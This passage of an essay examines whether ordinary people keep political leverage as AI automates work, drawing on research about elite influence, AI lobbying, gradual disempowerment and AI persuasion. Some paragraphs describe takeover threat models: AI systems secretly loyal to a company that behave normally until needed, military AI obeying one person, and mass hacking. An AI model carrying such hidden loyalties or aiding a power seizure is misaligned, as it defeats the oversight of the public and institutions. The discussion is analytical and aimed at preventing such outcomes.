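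Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data but counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference small enough to be chance. But policy changes that only the rich favoured were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle-income group favoured.

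Those figures also imply that 67 of middle-income Americans' 87 wins came from proposals that failed. Like the opponents of preemption and data centres, they mostly won by stopping things. Most of the wins for the rich also came from blocking proposals, but the share was smaller, at 58 of 98.

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, has argued with Gilens for more than a decade over how to interpret such results. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class, even on issues where the middle class and the rich differ. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens rejected this as a defence of the system, arguing that if people get what they want only because someone more powerful also wants it, they have no protection when the two disagree.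 He added that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

Enns (2026) has since made a more basic criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had tried to separate the influence of the rich from that of the poor by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten points. Enns argues that this choice created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Some of these policies were more popular with the rich and others with the poor. Combining the two sets can hide the fact that, within each, a policy's chances of adoption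 rise with its support.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the article with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), and one of his readers gave an example of how looking only at disagreements can mislead. Suppose politicians give equal weight to rich and poor. A policy supported by 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich then has the same chance of being adopted as one supported by 70% of the poor and 30% of the rich. Someone who looked only at those two policies would conclude that neither group's support makes a difference.

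When Enns analysed the public as a whole, policy followed its preferences, even after he allowed for the positions of business and other interest groups. He doesn't claim to have shown that rich and poor have equal influence, and he thinks these data can't show whether they do.

The critics have the better case on the narrow question of whether ordinary people have any influence. But neither side measured the people who pay for AI campaigns. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn together in Bakersfield, California. Marc Andreessen gave Leading the Future 160 times that much. Enns agreed with Gelman's suggestion that influence must rise steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top.

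### Whether the elite had to be divided

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith found that when companies stood together, they lost in Congress unless the public was on their side. His study of American lawmaking since the Second World War covered well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had taken a position, according to American Affairs. His finding is close to the opposite of the idea that ordinary people can win only when the powerful disagree, which would make their influence depend on a rivalry they don't control.

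Smith's explanation is that companies unite over subjects such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, which also get the most press coverage, so voters learn what is at stake and can punish a politician who sides with business. Smith argues that companies gain the most when they work with think tanks and similar organisations to shape what people believe government should do. That takes longer than an election campaign, and Build American AI's online ads were at best a crude version of it.

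Smith's finding doesn't mean that unity weakens business. Companies may unite because a popular bill already threatens them all, and they would probably have lost that fight anyway. Unity among companies also doesn't mean that elites as a whole were united, since politicians in Smith's cases were still competing for office, and unions or other organised groups may have opposed the companies.

The data-centre votes are the closest AI equivalent. Both AI networks favoured building AI, and no large developer campaigned for a moratorium, but residents won almost everywhere, largely without rich sponsors. Conserve Ohio, which Ruddock describes as a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported charter amendments in ten Ohio communities, and all ten passed. Democratic candidates also spent heavily on the issue, but most of that money came in the autumn, after Piqua's residents had organised and Ottawa's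 had gone to court. Local voters needed rules that let a petition force a binding vote, and in Ottawa a judge willing to enforce them, but they didn't need a split among AI companies.

Divisions mattered more where people had no such vote. Bores could not have paid for a campaign of that size without donors who opposed Leading the Future. Opponents of the moratorium needed Republican governors who disagreed with Cruz. Even then, the most useful division was often between politicians and had little to do with AI companies. Trahan moved towards floor preemption when her party was about to take over the House, although the companies' positions had hardly changed. Research that Grossmann discusses in *Which groups win policy under each party?* similarly finds that different groups get their way under Democrats and Republicans.

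A rival can also weaken a company that takes its case to the public, as OpenAI did by being willing to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon.

Scholars disagree about how divided American business is. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, compares two accounts, one in which corporate leaders have become too fragmented to influence policy together and one in which they remain united. Culpepper leans towards the first, citing the sociologist Mark Mizruchi, who thinks companies became less united partly because weakened unions no longer gave them a common enemy.

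AI companies have both opposed each other and acted together. They funded opposite sides in Manhattan, but OpenAI and several trade groups objected when the government blacklisted Anthropic, and six competitors signed the same accord. Their division over how to regulate AI may therefore not last if the public demands something that threatens all of them, such as a national limit on data centres.

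### What the competing factions left out

One of Gelman's readers offered a theory that would explain much of this. He suggested that the richest 1% rule but disagree with one another, so a policy reaches the agenda only if some faction of them supports it. Ordinary people can then help decide which faction wins. He admitted that the idea came from "staring at the world" rather than careful analysis. It would also be hard to test with data like Gilens's, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that are already on the agenda.

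National AI policy looks much like this. Leading the Future and Public First disagreed about safety rules and state powers, and those were the questions that reached Congress. Neither network asked voters whether companies should build much less AI. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but officials in Washington seriously considered slowing it down only after AI company employees, and then Amodei, had proposed it. The accord still contained no limit on pace, because Trump and several other signatories did not want one.

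The data-centre bans don't fit the theory, because voters in Edgewater and Ottawa adopted policies that neither AI network had offered them. Ordinary people can evidently put an issue on the agenda themselves, but only where a petition or a sympathetic council can get it onto a ballot. The United States has no national referendum, and local votes can't decide how fast companies such as OpenAI train new models.

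The missing choice may matter less to most voters than to AI's strongest opponents. Many voters use AI themselves, and polls on whether AI is moving too fast don't measure what people would give up to slow it down. Most voters say they want stricter safeguards, which is roughly what Public First, one of the two factions, supports, but they still didn't get a law.

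## What public support would be worth if human work were not needed

Full automation would take away the leverage that people get from their work, but they might keep some influence if the powerful went on competing for their support. This hopeful argument has five steps:

1. After automation, several elite factions remain, and none can simply overrule the others.
2. The factions want different things, so each tries to win control of policy.
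3. Popular backing makes a faction more likely to win.
4. Each faction therefore offers the public something for its backing.
5. The winner has to keep its promise.

For this to work, public backing has to affect who wins, and it is much less obvious that it would after automation.

### What a faction would pay

A faction should concede no more than its stake in winning, multiplied by the amount that public support adds to its chance of winning:

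largest concession = stake × (chance with support − chance without it)

Suppose that control of AI policy is worth $100 billion to a faction, and that public support would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It should then concede up to $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. If the public would otherwise support its rival and cut its chance to 40%, the difference is 20 points and the limit is $20 billion. All the numbers in this example are invented:

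| Situation | Stake | Chance with public support | Chance without it | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public supports this faction or nobody | $100 billion | 60% | 50% | $10 billion |
| The public supports this faction or its rival | $100 billion | 60% | 40% | $20 billion |
| The stake is huge and the public has little effect | $10 trillion | 50.1% | 50% | $10 billion |
| The stake is huge and the public has no effect | $10 trillion | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

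When factions compete for public support, each is willing to offer more for it, and what they actually offer comes closer to the most they would give. A faction with no competitor could win that support by offering the least people would accept.

Automation could make the stake much larger, because whoever controlled the machines would control most of the economy. People with very little effect on the outcome might then still be worth courting. But if they had no effect at all, they would gain nothing, even with $10 trillion at stake.

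A faction could also break its promise after winning. Today, voters can punish a broken promise at the next election, so a promise is most reliable when the winner expects another contest that the public can affect. Giving people shares or legal rights instead of yearly payments helps only if courts will still enforce them.

### What each channel depends on

The channels that people used in 2026 would not all fail together:

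| Channel | What gives it force today | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Officials, courts and armed forces that obey the result | Could last if the machines that replace them also obey |
| Purchases | Income, mostly from wages | Lost, except to people with property or state payments |
| Employees' refusal | Employers' need for staff | Lost |
| Building permits | Local votes, and courts that enforce them | Could last, but towns would need developers' taxes more |

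Workers can still achieve a good deal by refusing to work. In 2024, American dockworkers went on strike for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They won protection against fully automated equipment but not the ban, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated content as source material. Both groups used their bargaining power to slow the automation that threatens it. But union contracts expire, and a union has little bargaining power at the next renewal if the employer can replace its members by then.

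Most people can spend money only because they work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of the economy's income goes to workers. If a government replaced lost wages with payments, people could still use the money to boycott one company in favour of another, but they would have no similar leverage over whoever decided the payments. Anton Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that a government could stop the payments and the taxes that fund them without much changing total spending, because the taxpayers would spend the money instead.

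Governments would also depend less on ordinary people for revenue. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its revenue from sources such as oil sales and can use it to keep the army and the rich loyal. Norway shows that oil money needn't destroy a democracy, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work.

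A town could still refuse data centres, because even an automated company would need land and electricity. But residents without wages would find it harder to turn down a developer's tax payments, and Harwood's voters were reluctant to risk losing such payments even while people had jobs.

Voting doesn't depend directly on having a job. Retired people don't work, but politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. But an election result takes effect only if officials hand over power and soldiers refuse any order to keep the loser in office. Automated forces would weaken two limits that Kulveit and colleagues see on governments. A government can't treat people too badly if it recruits its soldiers and police from among them, and individual soldiers and police can disobey.

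Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways someone could turn such forces against a government or its voters. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to it and behave normally until it needs them. A country or company with a large lead in hacking might take control of many systems at once.

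The same technology could make elections safer. Machines that reliably obeyed the law would not join a coup, which human soldiers sometimes do. A divided elite could help the public most here, because a faction that doesn't know who will command the army in five years has good reason to want an army that obeys election results. The factions would have to agree on this before any of them controlled the machines.

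Even then, elections would lose one of their traditional advantages. When armies consisted of ordinary men, the losing side could use the vote count to estimate how a fight would go. The count would be little help in predicting a fight between machines. Factions might still prefer an election to a war, but they could also settle their dispute privately, without involving voters.

In principle, engineers could build a replacement for the strike into the machines. Automated factories might, for example, need a coded permission to run, which would lapse if more than a quarter of citizens withdrew their consent. People would again have something to withhold, but only while the owners couldn't remove the requirement. The system would therefore depend on the same courts and armed forces as the vote does.

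### Whether institutions would outlast the need for workers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people control large institutions explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the institutions can't function without them. Implicit control is easy to overlook because it has always been there. They think it explains much of why governments and markets serve people as well as they do, and they expect voting and buying to become less effective as it disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it, since companies replace staff to keep up with competitors and governments automate to keep up with other countries.

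This is a serious problem for the hopeful argument because competition would then work against ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. Rivalry between countries made rulers need more of all three. If machines did the fighting and the work, the same rivalry would favour countries that spent on machines instead of schools. Competing factions seek whatever helps them win, and that might no longer include popular support.

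The obvious remedy, state payments funded by taxes on AI, could make people more dependent on a government that no longer depended on them economically. Kulveit and colleagues support much of this argument with historical comparisons. But in every case they could draw on, states still needed people to some extent, so we can't learn from those cases what would happen if that need disappeared.

Leicht expects a slower decline. He describes three views of what holds up welfare and democracy:

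- On the "thin veneer" view, people have rights because they can strike or revolt, and they would lose those rights soon after losing that power.
- On the "deep utopia" view, societies share more as they grow richer, and AI would make supporting everyone cheap. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, argues this.
- On the "thick veneer" view, which Leicht holds, institutions would survive automation for a while through habit and shared values. They would then decay, and people would have no leverage left with which to rebuild them.

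He thinks people accept redistribution partly because they work, face similar risks and can imagine losing their own jobs. The owners of an automated economy wouldn't share that experience. He also doubts that the low cost of supporting people would protect them, since the United States cut foreign aid even though the sums were small and the reported benefits large.

Foreign aid is an imperfect test because the people who lost it couldn't vote in American elections. Pensioners are a better test, and their case suggests that votes can protect people who don't work. But today's workers expect to become pensioners, which is the kind of shared risk that Leicht thinks automation would remove.

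People might also get little warning. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by other economists, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers might feel well off shortly before they lost their bargaining power. Leicht therefore wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt, though he would rather speed up institutions than slow AI. He doesn't think current technology is leading to full automation, but leading AI researchers give a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human task by 2047, according to Hadshar.

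### Elections that decide less

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, puts more weight on what powerful people can do without help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade many people to cooperate, but a small group with enough AI workers would not have to. In a December 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she called people's labour "nonseizable", because someone can lock up a worker but can't take away their ability to work and use it. But AI could make that labour worthless without anyone seizing it.

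Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that people would never give up voting rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that the United States probably wouldn't take away the vote. She imagined that elections would continue, but party insiders would choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems. The candidates would compete to offer the most generous state payments, and people would go along with this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and what to invest in.

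Public support would still decide who won these elections, but the winners would control less. The public might receive a great deal of money and have almost no say over how companies developed AI or what governments did with it. Hadshar thinks even a comfortable version of this would be much worse than proper representation. Others might gladly take the money, but they would have no way to make the payments continue if the oligarchs later changed their minds.

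### Owners who still want customers

Some owners of technology might want ordinary people to have money to spend because those people are their customers. Saint-Paul (2025) models this idea in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has its own "oligarch", who owns the modern way of making it. When AI replaces the oligarchs' skilled staff, everyone is left with the same low wage for unskilled work. The makers of necessities keep all their customers and save on staff, but the makers of luxuries lose their customers and would benefit from a tax on profits that gave people more to spend.

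To illustrate the model's rules with invented numbers, suppose each worker earns $160 and every good costs $10, of which $8 is profit. A worker can buy 16 goods. A 25% tax on profits, paid out to workers, would give each of them $40, enough to buy four more. For each worker, the makers of those four goods would gain $6 per good, or $24 in total, while the makers of the first 16 would lose $2 per good, or $32.

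Whether there is a tax depends on how the owners settle their disagreement. If one owner decides for everyone, as the middle voter does in simple models of elections, there will be a tax if that owner produces the twentieth good. If the owners compete by paying politicians, opponents of the tax can offer up to $32 per worker and supporters only up to $24. Saint-Paul proves that in his model this kind of lobbying always reduces redistribution to zero.

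In this model, the rich are divided and one side would profit from helping the public, but the public still gets nothing when policy goes to the highest bidder. The public could therefore need both a divided elite and a form of competition in which votes count for more than money.

In the model, if popular pressure makes high taxes unavoidable after automation, the makers of necessities may pay politicians to block AI altogether. The makers of luxuries may also pay to block it if they value staying in business for its own sake, because AI without redistribution would put them out of business.

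Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs control policy, so his model can't show whether ordinary people would lose political power. It also doesn't cover full automation, because people in it still earn wages from unskilled work. If those wages fell to zero, workers would have nothing to spend, and a tax on the profits from selling to them would raise nothing.

### If the factions make a deal

Factions could agree not to compete for public support. In the first invented example, where the stake is $100 billion, suppose one faction pays the full $20 billion for that support. Its 60% chance of winning is worth $60 billion, or $40 billion after the payment. Its rival's 40% chance is also worth $40 billion. If neither had offered the public anything, each would have had an even chance, worth $50 billion, so a truce would leave both $10 billion better off.

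Such a truce is hard to keep because a faction could gain almost $10 billion by secretly courting the public. If public support raised a faction's chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would gain at most $100 million by cheating, and might not risk starting a contest. Factions are therefore most likely to collude when the public already has little effect.

Hadshar suggested in the interview that AI systems could permanently enforce a deal dividing the world's resources between rival powers, though she wasn't sure this would be technically possible. If it were, the public could lose its influence even if the elite never united and no one faction won.

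### If one faction wins

A faction has reason to seek support only if that support could change whether it wins. Hadshar describes how AI could make a contest so one-sided that support would make no difference. A company whose AI improved itself might pull far ahead of its competitors and keep growing faster than the rest of the world until it held nearly all the wealth. Or a small group might stage a coup with automated forces. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters persuaded other troops not to intervene.

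Such a victory could be unusually hard to reverse. Hadshar pointed out that foreign rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A power that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals.

Other factions have good reason to prevent this, because most powerful people would lose if one rival took everything. Hadshar considers their self-interest a reason for hope. They might form an alliance against the leader and want the public to join it. But they would have to see the danger in time, and the leader would have a strong incentive to hide it or to buy off possible opponents one by one.

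Measures against one faction can also strengthen another. Auditors who check AI systems for secret loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but they could also remove a company's means of shutting down its systems if a government misused them to seize power. Hadshar raised this problem herself, and one measure she favours is giving several branches of government access to the best AI. Like the separation of powers, this is meant to preserve competition for power instead of trusting one side to behave well.

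### If AI can produce the support

A faction that could easily change people's minds would have less need to offer them anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compares AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers gave the human persuaders increasing amounts of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research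 and could win up to £1,000. Some of them then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
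| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage came largely from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

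In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so each 14-minute chat cost roughly £2.80 in pay. At that rate, a faction could pay 150 million voters to have one conversation each for about £420 million. That is a small fraction of the $10 billion concession in the invented example, which a faction would not make if it could produce the support for much less. The comparison is crude because people who wouldn't sign up for such a study may be harder to persuade, and a 13-point shift in agreement with a policy is not the same as a vote.

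Most of the effect on opinions also faded within months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading matters less in an election, because a campaign could hold the conversations just before people voted. It could also repeat them, though nobody has tested whether that would make the effect last. Reaching people might be harder, since few voters would choose to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger.

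Rival factions could use the same technology. If their AI systems were about equally persuasive, their efforts might roughly cancel out, and a real concession could again be decisive. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. So a frontier developer could have an advantage over every faction that had to rent AI, including the government.

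Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Hadshar thinks AI could let large numbers of people organise much faster than they can now. Organising would help them use a vote or a permit that still had force, but it wouldn't replace the leverage they had when they could withhold their work. A faction that still needed their votes might also win them with fewer concessions, by persuading people to ask only for what it was already willing to give.
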